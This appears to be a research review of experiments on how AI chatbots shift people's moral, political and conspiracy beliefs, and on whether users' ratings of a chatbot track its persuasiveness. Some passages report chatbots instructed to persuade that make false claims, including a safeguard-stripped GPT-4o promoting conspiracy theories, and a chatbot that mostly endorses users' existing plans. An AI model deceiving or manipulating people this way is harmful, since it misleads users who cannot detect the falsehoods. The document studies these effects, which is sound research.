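The table cannot show how much regression took place, because nobody measured r for these scenarios and these people. The amount also depends on the mean. If the mean were 5.5, nearer to the first ratings in the control condition, an r of 0.7 would predict a larger fall and a smaller rise than those observed.

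Psychologists have made this mistake before, taking regression to the mean for conformity. In some experiments, participants rated the attractiveness of faces, saw what they were told was a group's average rating, and later rated the faces again. A computer generated the group's rating by adding up to three points to the participant's first rating or subtracting up to three from it, so the group's rating was mostly lower for faces first rated high and higher for faces first rated low. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, repeated the procedure with 13 students but never showed them the group's ratings. The usual analysis still showed an apparent conformity effect, which disappeared when the analysis controlled for each face's first rating.

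*Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* (Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons, 2015) used a control group to study the same kind of procedure. It confirmed that regression distorts the results, but also found that the group had an influence that regression could not explain.

Teng and colleagues report a similar check in their supplement. They split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below, and compared each set with the persuaded ratings that began on the same side. Neither set of control ratings moved significantly over the five minutes of conversation, while the persuaded ratings moved in both directions. The difference between persuaded and control ratings was clear for stricter judgements (p = 0.008) and only just significant for more lenient ones (p = 0.045).

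This check makes the right comparison, because the control ratings should also have drifted towards the middle if r over five minutes were as low as 0.7. Any drift was too small to detect, so regression is unlikely to explain all of the immediate shift, especially the shift towards strictness. However, the samples are small, and the test for strictness apparently included 23 people.

The check gives less support to the claim that the effects lasted. Between the second rating and the follow-up, control ratings that had begun above 5 fell significantly (p = 0.005), while those a chatbot had argued about held steady. The researchers read this as regression among the controls and lasting persuasion among the rest. But it also means that the control ratings were moving closer to the others without any chatbot arguing about them. The researchers do not report a test comparing the two sets' changes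 from first rating to follow-up, which would show whether a gap remained after two weeks. For ratings that began below 5, the gap did not narrow significantly, but the follow-up comparison involved even fewer people.

### The persuasion index

Regression to the mean also affects the persuasion index, the single figure that Teng and colleagues use for the chatbot's overall impact. The index divides each change in rating by the first rating. In the persuasive condition, a change counts as positive if it goes the way the chatbot was pushing, so a fall from 8 and a rise from 3 both raise the index. In the control condition, a rise always counts as positive and a fall as negative, so movements towards the middle from above and below partly cancel.

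If nobody persuaded anyone, but one rating drifted from 3 to 4 and another from 8 to 7, the rule for the persuasive condition would give changes of +0.33 and +0.125, averaging 0.23. The rule for the control condition would give +0.33 and −0.125, averaging 0.10. The same drift would therefore look more than twice as large in the persuasive condition. Real drift over five minutes is probably much smaller, but the index would still be biased towards showing persuasion.

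The reported averages immediately after the conversation were 0.087 for the persuasive chatbot and −0.020 for the neutral one. The printed effect size (d) for this comparison rises from 0.181 at that point to 0.413 at follow-up, which suggests that the effect more than doubled. But calculating d from the t-values gives 0.49 (3.514 ÷ √51) immediately after the conversation and 0.31 (2.081 ÷ √45) at follow-up, suggesting that the effect shrank.

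One way to make the index fair is to score each control rating as if a chatbot had tried to push it towards the middle. A better design would choose the direction of persuasion by coin toss for every scenario. Someone who started at 8 would then be as likely to hear arguments for strictness as for leniency, and regression to the mean would affect both groups equally.

### What similar ratings can show

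The two chatbots did not differ significantly in liking (t = 1.586, p = 0.119) or convincingness (t = −0.789, p = 0.434). Teng and colleagues describe them as "equally likable and convincing", but non-significant results don't establish that. The data are compatible with no difference, and may also be compatible with a fairly large one.

A confidence interval shows which differences remain plausible. With 53 people, the t-values convert as follows:

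| Rating | t | Difference (t ÷ √53) | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 1.586 | 0.22 SD | −0.05 to 0.49 SD |
| Convincingness | −0.789 | −0.11 SD | −0.38 to 0.16 SD |

If the signs follow the order in which the researchers name the chatbots, participants liked the persuasive one slightly more and found it slightly less convincing. The intervals exclude large differences in either rating but include moderate ones. Participants might have liked the persuasive chatbot almost half a standard deviation more, or found it over a third of a standard deviation less convincing.

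An experiment of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.39 SD. It would miss a difference of 0.28 SD about half the time and one of 0.2 SD about seven times in ten. Teng and colleagues do not report the average ratings or their spread, so these figures cannot be reliably converted into points on the nine-point scale. If the differences between a person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 0.28 SD would be about 0.4 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference in ratings almost as large as the half-point shift towards leniency that it detected.

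A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Under a common default assumption about how large a real difference would be, the data on convincingness are roughly five times as likely if there is no difference between the two chatbots as if there is one. This is moderate evidence that they seemed about equally convincing. For liking, the ratio is only about two, which is close to no evidence either way.

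Even identical ratings would not show that people were unaware of being influenced, because the two chatbots had different conversations. One asked people to reconsider a moral judgement, and the other had instructions to keep them entertained while they talked about pets. It isn't clear what participants meant when they rated how convincing the second chatbot was, since it wasn't trying to convince them of anything. They may have been rating how sensible or fluent it sounded. Participants might also have given both chatbots a 7 for liking for unrelated reasons, one because a conversation about dogs was pleasant and the other because a conversation about a bad manager was absorbing.

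The chatbots also looked alike. Both appeared in the same window and used the same model, and both were instructed to be empathetic, neutral and concise and to end each turn with a question. Participants who thought they were using one chatbot throughout may have given it similar scores in every round, whatever it had just said.

The ratings also do not measure whether participants noticed that the chatbot was steering the conversation. Someone who noticed might still think its points were good and rate it just as highly, and someone who did not might find it dull. Teng and colleagues could have asked participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do, or whether it had influenced them, as some studies of moral advice do.

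The researchers also do not report whether people who rated the chatbot higher changed their judgements more. Each participant had four persuasive conversations, each with its own ratings and its own shift in judgement, so one could use the data to test whether the same person moved further after the conversations they found more convincing. Comparing one person with another would be less informative, since with 53 people one can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.37 or more. That is close to the average of 0.41 found for health messages, so a somewhat weaker link could easily go unnoticed.

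### Other experiments on moral judgement

Several other experiments from 2025 and 2026 also found that AI can shift moral judgements, and one of them avoids the problem of regression to the mean. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 124 people to one of two chatbots. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that does the most good overall. Because assignment was random, any regression to the mean should have been about the same in both groups.

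The participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they judged them again after discussing each one with their chatbot, and two weeks after that they judged them alone once more. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to the better outcome, so the deontological and utilitarian views conflict. In the other half, the harm achieves little, so the act is wrong on both views. Comparing a person's answers to the two halves gives a separate score for their leaning towards each view.

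The groups began with similar scores. After the conversations, the deontological chatbot's users scored 0.90 SD higher on deontological leanings than the other group, and the utilitarian chatbot's users scored 0.98 SD higher on utilitarian leanings. Two weeks later the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73 SD, but this is still better evidence of a lasting effect than the Hong Kong experiment offers. By contrast, *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, concluded that advice from robots shifted choices temporarily and that people often returned towards their first preferences after hearing a different view.

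In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Among 274 Americans, each chatbot again strengthened the leaning it argued from, the deontological by 0.77 SD and the utilitarian by 0.67 SD. Participants then gave their views on 11 policies the chatbots had not discussed, such as mandatory vaccination and restrictions on firearms. In a statistical model, the increase in deontological leanings was linked to lower support for ten of them. The model assumes that the change in leanings caused the change in support, but random assignment to chatbots does not establish this.

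In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues asked 130 people in Japan to judge two well-known dilemmas, then showed them an argument by ChatGPT against whatever they had decided. In one dilemma, participants decided whether to switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five. In the other, they decided whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. About 32 per cent reversed their judgement in the switch case and 37 per cent in the footbridge case. People with low confidence in their first judgement were more likely to reverse it, but general trust in AI did not predict who would.

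The experiment had no control group that answered twice without a counterargument. As a rough benchmark, 10 per cent of the people in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study crossed the midpoint on the footbridge dilemma within a week without anyone arguing against them. Crossing was easier in the Japanese experiment because its scale, unlike theirs, had no neutral middle option. Even so, that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 10 and 37 per cent.

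Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot's reasons are what persuade people. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had people in Russia answer moral dilemmas aloud after hearing recorded answers, presented as an AI's, that most people there would reject. Participants who also heard a sentence or two of justification conformed considerably more (by 0.80 SD) than those who heard only the answers. By contrast, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on the footbridge dilemma influenced readers about equally with or without an argument.

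### Where ratings and persuasion came apart

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) measured both how far advice swayed people and what they thought of the adviser. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 when someone online will pay $300. In their first study, 189 people in Britain read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the researchers told some readers that a philosopher had. Readers rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI and, when the advice was generous, as more trustworthy. The label made no significant difference to how far the advice swayed them.

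The second study varied the chatbot's behaviour. First, 490 people asked a chatbot called AdviceAI questions of their own. It gave useful answers to half of them and useless answers to the rest. One useless answer recommended daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33. Everyone then received sensible, prewritten advice on the main dilemma, in favour of either the selfish or the generous choice.

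The two kinds of advice moved judgements about 24 points apart on a 100-point scale among people who had met the useful chatbot, and about 29 points apart among those who had met the useless one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from the useless chatbot being 15 points more persuasive to its being 5 points less persuasive. This null result is more informative than most because it shows that the useful chatbot's much higher ratings gave it an advantage of 5 points at most, and perhaps none.

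People also rated AdviceAI as more trustworthy when it favoured the generous choice, but the selfish advice changed their answers more, by an average of 22 points compared with 15. Most had leaned towards generosity to begin with, so selfish advice had more room to move them.

A third study, with 663 people, tested only selfish advice and varied the reasons given for it. Good reasons were no more persuasive than a recommendation that gave no reasons and restated the dilemma to add length, although people rated the chatbot highest when it gave good reasons. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, received the lowest ratings and moved people about 7 points away from the recommendation.

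In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for a real prize of £97 and chose how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before choosing, some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest got no advice. Participants found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 SD, and rated the AI as more trustworthy. Average donations were £25.80 after talking with the AI, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

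Neither the AI nor the human advisers were told to argue for giving more or less, and when they suggested a sum, it averaged £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for people. Because both recommended much the same amount, the experiment does not show that convincing advice fails to persuade. It also does not show that the AI had no effect. The confidence interval for its effect on donations, compared with no advice, runs from about £10 less to £1 more, and Maier and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of only 2.4 in favour of no difference. Participants' ratings did reflect how the AI behaved. It wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, gave reasons far more often and endorsed what the participant was already planning in 87 per cent of conversations, against 47 per cent for people.

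## Political experiments that record both ratings and opinion change

The experiments on moral judgement each had between about 50 and 700 participants. Political experiments are often far larger, and some compare several chatbots or several versions of the same one. They provide strong evidence that a chatbot can change people's political opinions in a single conversation. Those that also collect ratings can show whether people like the more persuasive chatbots more or find them more convincing.

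### How far chatbots move political opinions

In the largest study, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect was 11.8 percentage points for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

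The researchers also randomly varied how the models tried to persuade. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an average effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for those told to present plenty of facts and evidence. Two gentler approaches did worse than the basic instruction. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views and listens before arguing. The other was moral reframing, which ties the issue to values the person already holds. A likeable persuader might use either approach, but the result doesn't show whether users liked those chatbots more.

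Hause Lin and colleagues studied elections, also in 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, a small effect, but larger than that of the average political advertisement. Effects were larger where opinions were less settled. In Massachusetts, a chatbot moved opinions on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part before their countries' elections, and that those whose chatbot argued for a candidate they favoured less moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

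Lin and colleagues looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the chatbots' messages. Supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of persuasion, while emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were less effective.

These are effects of overt persuasion, since Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) instead tested arguments slipped into conversations about other things.

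### Chatbots against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is more useful for judging ratings because it shows how the same change in a chatbot affected both ratings and persuasion. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the three experiments about policy, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals before and after typing messages to a partner for about 14 minutes. The researchers randomly paired each participant with an AI that argued for the proposal, a human who did the same, or ChatGPT-4o chatting about something unrelated to politics. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

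They sought out three groups of people who might beat the AI. They held a three-week tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the proposals. They also hired 19 professional fundraisers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations on doorsteps or in the street during their careers.

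| Persuader | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

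The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The tool narrowed the gap between them and the AI, but the debaters' improvement of about one point could have been due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48 per cent of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with humans, depending on the group. Most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later.

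In 71 per cent of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, on their partner's values, or on open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, so its greater persuasiveness did not come from sounding more certain.

Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore made a constrained version of the AI that wrote about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before sending each message. This version was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its effect was 4.2 points smaller than that of the unconstrained AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), a loss of roughly 30 per cent.

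### How the ratings responded

After each conversation, participants rated their partner on seven scales from 0 to 100. Five of the ratings changed as follows when the AI had to write at human speed and length.

| Rating | Change under the constraint (points) |
|---|---|
| Strength of the partner's arguments | About −11.8 |
| How much the participant learned | About −11.8 |
| Feeling understood | −6.8 |
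| Enjoyment of the conversation | −6.4 |
| How human the partner seemed | +7.5 |

Of these ratings, argument strength is the closest to convincingness, and enjoyment is the closest to liking. Both fell along with persuasion, so a company could have used either one to pick the more persuasive of the two versions, though argument strength was the clearer signal. Choosing the version whose partner seemed more human would have led the company to the less persuasive one.

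Participants were randomly assigned to one version or the other, so the constraint caused the changes in both ratings and persuasion. But the experiment compared only two chatbots, and a rating unrelated to persuasion would pick the more persuasive of two half the time. Agreement in one such comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well enjoyment would rank ten or twenty chatbots by persuasiveness.

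The constraint also changed several things at once. Enjoyment may have fallen because participants had to wait a minute and a half for two or three sentences, and persuasion because the messages held less information. If so, making a chatbot less pleasant in another way might not make it less persuasive. The slow, short messages probably also explain why the constrained AI seemed more human. Participants could end the conversation after two exchanges, but they stayed about as long with the constrained AI (6.4 exchanges on average) as with the unconstrained one (6.5).

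A point on one scale may also not be equivalent to a point on another. If most people gave similar answers about enjoyment but very different answers about argument strength, a fall of 6.4 points in enjoyment could be as many standard deviations as a fall of 11.8 in argument strength. The figures suggest that the constraint affected how informed people felt more than how much rapport they felt, but they do not show that one rating is exactly twice as sensitive as the other.

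### Claims, learning and being lied to

The researchers think the AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it could fit into a conversation. They used software to count fact-checkable claims, and found that the unconstrained AI made about 37 per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect (a correlation of 0.94). The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone.

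They measured the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, where each additional claim counts for less than the one before, and going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. When they controlled for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer distinguishable from zero. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone is a weaker explanation.

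Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found the same pattern across the eight sets of instructions in their earlier *Science* study. The estimated correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, with a very wide margin of error (0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The constrained AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their facts more carefully, or did something else useful that counting claims doesn't measure.

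It is also unclear why more claims persuade more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little to the effect, or that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. That would be a rule of thumb like those Chaiken described, but based on the message rather than the speaker.

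If information drives persuasion, ratings of learning and argument strength should track changes in opinion, because people can tell a conversation full of facts from one with few. These ratings may not track effects on actions. In their second petition experiment, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that the average amount people said they had learned correlated at 0.85 with the effect on their attitudes and at −0.16 with the effect on whether they signed. Their first experiment had similar results. Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. A campaign that judged its chatbots by how much people felt they had learned could therefore choose one that changes opinions but gets few people to sign.

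Low suspicion and high ratings for learning are also almost no guide to whether a chatbot's claims were accurate. In the experiments with human persuaders, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and these ratings correlated at only 0.05 with the actual share of inaccurate claims. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. To spot a false statistic about British housing, for example, a participant would have to know the true one already or stop to look it up.

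False claims do not seem especially persuasive in themselves. In the *Science* study, telling a large Llama model to invent information slightly increased its share of inaccurate claims without making it more persuasive. A chatbot that has to make dozens of claims may run out of accurate ones. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

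### When being persuaded raises the ratings

A fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured donations, and its results show why ratings are a poor guide to what made a persuader effective. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, or had a neutral conversation with a chatbot. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the neutral conversation, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

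The 14 questions on which participants rated the AI above the canvassers covered seven strategies, with two questions each. The AI's instructions make it more plausible that simply feeling convinced raised these scores. The researchers had told it to pursue one strategy, explaining what individual donations achieve, and it scored 10.3 points higher than the canvassers on that strategy. Yet its lead was larger on two strategies that its instructions did not mention, at 15.0 points for helping people plan when and how to act and 12.6 points for moving them from small commitments to larger ones.

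An invented example shows how persuasion could produce such a result. Suppose the AI and a canvasser make exactly the same emotional appeals. People who end up convinced rate those appeals at 70 out of 100, because they look back on the conversation favourably, and people who remain unconvinced rate them at 50. The AI convinces 60 people in 100 and the canvasser convinces 40:

AI's average rating = 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62

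canvasser's average rating = 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58

The AI scores four points higher than the canvasser for emotional appeals, although it used no more of them. The same would happen with every other item on the questionnaire.

In the real experiment, this process probably explains only part of the difference. People who talked with the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who talked with a canvasser. If giving alone produced the 10.3-point gap, and ratings rose in proportion to the amount given, people who gave the whole pound would have rated their partner about 70 points higher than people who gave nothing, an enormous effect on a 100-point scale. The calculation is rough, since a person can be convinced and still keep the pound, but it suggests that participants were also responding to something the AI wrote. The AI may well have used more of every strategy, which independent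 readers could check by counting the strategies in the transcripts.

The constrained AI's persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller, and its rating for argument strength was 11.8 points lower. If the weaker persuasion alone had lowered the rating, each point of opinion change would have to add 2.8 points to perceived argument strength. More likely, the rating fell mostly because the messages had less substance.

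Whether this matters depends on how the ratings are used. If being convinced makes people rate a chatbot highly, a high rating is still a sign that they were convinced, and may be a better sign for that reason. But the rating would not show which technique convinced them, and raising a chatbot's ratings in some other way would not necessarily make it more persuasive. On the more general questions, participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable than the canvassers. Those impressions could have led them to give more, resulted from being persuaded, or come from how the AI wrote.

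### Chatbots that take the user's side

In these policy and charity experiments, the AI and the humans it was compared with argued for the same thing. Ratings are a much less reliable guide to persuasion when one chatbot supports what the user is inclined to believe and another disputes it.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. A chatbot then argued either that the theory was true or that it was false, with the side chosen at random, and participants rated their confidence again. The first experiment had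 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed.

| First experiment | Promoting the theory | Debunking it |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief (points) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Gave new information (1–10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The promoter and debunker chatbots moved beliefs about equally far in opposite directions. The promoter's effect was about 1.5 points larger, but that difference could easily be due to chance, with a confidence interval from 1 point in the debunker's favour to 4 points in the promoter's. Participants still rated the promoter 0.37 SD higher on new information, 0.33 SD higher on argument strength and 0.42 SD higher on collaboration. They rated the two about equally biased.

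A second experiment with 814 people used the ordinary GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. The promoter raised belief by 11.9 points and the debunker lowered it by 12.9, a difference that could again be due to chance. Participants again rated the promoter higher on all three measures, by about 0.3 to 0.4 SD. Judging by these ratings, the promoter was the more persuasive chatbot in both experiments, but there is no good evidence that it changed beliefs more than the debunker did.

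Ratings of argument strength were as misleading here as ratings of collaboration. The constrained AI's lower score for argument strength therefore does not show that such ratings work for all comparisons between chatbots. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants preferred the promoter because they had picked theories they found partly credible. The debunker had to question their judgement, while the promoter supported it. They also think the promoter's claims may have seemed more informative because they were more surprising.

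The debunking chatbot received lower ratings but produced most of the very large changes of opinion. It moved 16 per cent of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent for the promoting chatbot, which more often produced small shifts.

The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who talked with a chatbot about something else. The figures therefore measure how much opinions changed, which may differ from how much the chatbots persuaded people. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, any general drift in opinion would inflate one group's change and reduce the other's. If everyone would have become one point more sceptical without persuasion, the promoter's true effect in the first experiment would be 14.6 points and the debunker's 11.1. In the second experiment, the same drift would also put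 the promoter ahead, by 12.9 points to 11.9. An equal drift towards belief would put the debunker ahead in both experiments.

Participants gave their ratings before learning that the promoter might have lied. In the first experiment, 26.5 per cent of the promoter's checkable claims were clearly false, compared with 11.8 per cent of the debunker's, yet trust in AI rose more among people who talked with the promoter. Another chatbot then corrected the false claims, and belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to below its starting level.

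In a third experiment, both chatbots were told to use only accurate arguments. The debunker still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but the promoter now raised it by only 4.6. One reason is that the promoter sometimes argued against the theory, but it was also considerably less persuasive than before when it argued for it. This qualifies the finding that a claim's accuracy makes little difference to how persuasive it is. Plenty of true facts support most tax or housing policies, but far fewer support the theory of a secret plot to control people from aircraft, so a chatbot that may not invent evidence has fewer arguments to make for it.

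When the same four experiments were pooled, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. For each standard deviation of trust, the gap in belief between those who heard the promoter and those who heard the debunker grew by 5.4 points. Participants reported their trust before the conversation, so persuasion can't have caused it, although people who trust AI may also differ in other ways. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Trust may therefore help identify who is open to persuasion, even though ratings did not show which chatbot was more persuasive.

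*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) also found that opinion change differed considerably from how persuasive people thought the models were. Participants, whether critical of a topic or in favour of it, changed their opinions more after talking with a model that took the opposite view. This is partly expected, because a person who already agrees with a chatbot has less room to move towards its view.

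*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that directly varied whether a chatbot agreed with its user. The researchers asked 83 students whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each student then discussed the question for five to ten rounds with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed, or gave arguments on both sides. Afterwards the students discussed it with a person working for the researchers, and then rated the chatbot.

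| Chatbot | Participants | Changed position | Trust in the chatbot (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 27 | 59% | 4.56 |
| Balanced | 29 | 31% | 5.49 |
| Agreeing | 27 | 33% | 5.17 |

The opposing chatbot changed the most minds but earned the least trust. The trust questions covered whether its advice seemed credible and free of a hidden agenda, so trust here is closer to convincingness than to liking. Participants' comments about the opposing chatbot were more favourable than their trust ratings. Those who found it useful often praised its logic and reasoning, while people who talked to the agreeing one tended to call it friendly and knowledgeable. Three people found the opposing chatbot pushy or rigid. Two trusted it less because they noticed that it switched sides after they did, which it had to do to keep disagreeing.

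The statistical evidence is stronger for the difference in trust than for the difference in persuasion. The opposing chatbot changed significantly more positions than the balanced one (p < 0.05), but not significantly more than the agreeing one. Repeating the researchers' test on the second comparison gives a p-value of about 0.06, which suggests a difference in the same direction but is inconclusive. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so one different answer could have changed whether either comparison was statistically significant. The experiment also covered only one fairly abstract topic, which few people regard as part of their identity, and used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old by 2026.

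The study's measure of opinion also favours the opposing chatbot. Song and colleagues sorted answers into support, opposition and no clear position, and counted any move between categories as a change, such as going from "I agree" to "I'm not sure". A third of students changed category even after talking with a chatbot that agreed with them. But the measure missed any change within a category, such as from mild agreement to certainty, although strengthening an existing view is the influence one would expect an agreeable chatbot to have.

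## Experiments that make a chatbot more likeable or less trusted

The opposing chatbot in Song and colleagues' experiment changed the most minds and was the least trusted, but it also made different arguments from the other two. Other researchers have tried to change people's impression of a chatbot through warnings, labels, flattery, friendliness and voices, while keeping its arguments as similar as possible.

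### Why researchers change impressions at random

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, point out a weakness in an earlier study by Goel and colleagues, which measured how neutral people thought AI was but did not try to change that perception. People who think AI is neutral may also use it more or have less settled opinions, and either could explain why it persuades them. Randomly assigning some people to read that a chatbot is biased removes this problem, because any later difference in opinion between the groups beyond chance must result, directly or indirectly, from what they read.

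The gap still need not come from the impression alone. A chatbot builds each reply on what the user has just written, so a suspicious user who demands evidence gets a different conversation from a trusting one. Changing the chatbot's manner can alter the conversation even more, because a chatbot with instructions to be agreeable will pick facts that suit the user as well as kinder words. In symbols:

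total effect = effect through the impression + effect through everything else

Random assignment measures the total effect of changing the chatbot or how it is presented. Warnings and labels come closest to isolating the effect of people's impression of the chatbot, because they leave its instructions alone and affect the conversation only through the user. If everyone reads the same prewritten reply, the chatbot's words can't differ. If a friendlier manner barely raises people's ratings of the chatbot, a finding of no effect on their opinions is only weak evidence about what liking does.

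### Warnings of political bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their experiment in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal), and those who agreed at least moderately then discussed it with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1. The chatbot had three replies to persuade them of the economists' view. The researchers told it to use whatever arguments, tone and style would persuade best, without inventing evidence.

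Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first saw only a waiting screen. The second read an even-handed warning that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Republicans read about mainstream media and progressive websites, and Democrats about cable news and conservative websites. The fourth read the same partisan warning and facts about the donations and remarks of Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the opposing party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

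Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points with no warning, 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 points after the longer one. The shorter warning therefore removed 23 per cent of the opinion change, and the longer one removed 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent). The longer warning also cut the share of people who completely abandoned the belief from 34 to 22 per cent. The even-handed warning had no detectable effect, and the margin of error rules out a reduction in opinion change of more than about 17 per cent.

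These losses are in opinion change, which probably includes some regression to the mean because the researchers selected people who agreed with the belief. If regression to the mean accounted for 0.20 of the 1.20 points, the longer warning would have removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00, or 34 per cent of the real persuasion.

The longer warning also lowered what people said about ChatGPT and about AI in general.

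| Outcome | Effect of the longer partisan warning (SD) |
|---|---|
| Persuasion towards the economists' view | −0.22 |
| Rated persuasiveness of the chatbot | −0.31 |
| Support for politicians using AI to research policy | −0.24 |
| Willingness to have AI challenge their opinions again | −0.20 |
| Trust in AI chatbots to give reliable information | −0.10 |

The group that ChatGPT persuaded less also rated it as less persuasive. General trust in AI was lower in that group too, but by only a third as much. Participants rated ChatGPT after giving their final opinion, so the weaker persuasion may partly explain the lower rating.

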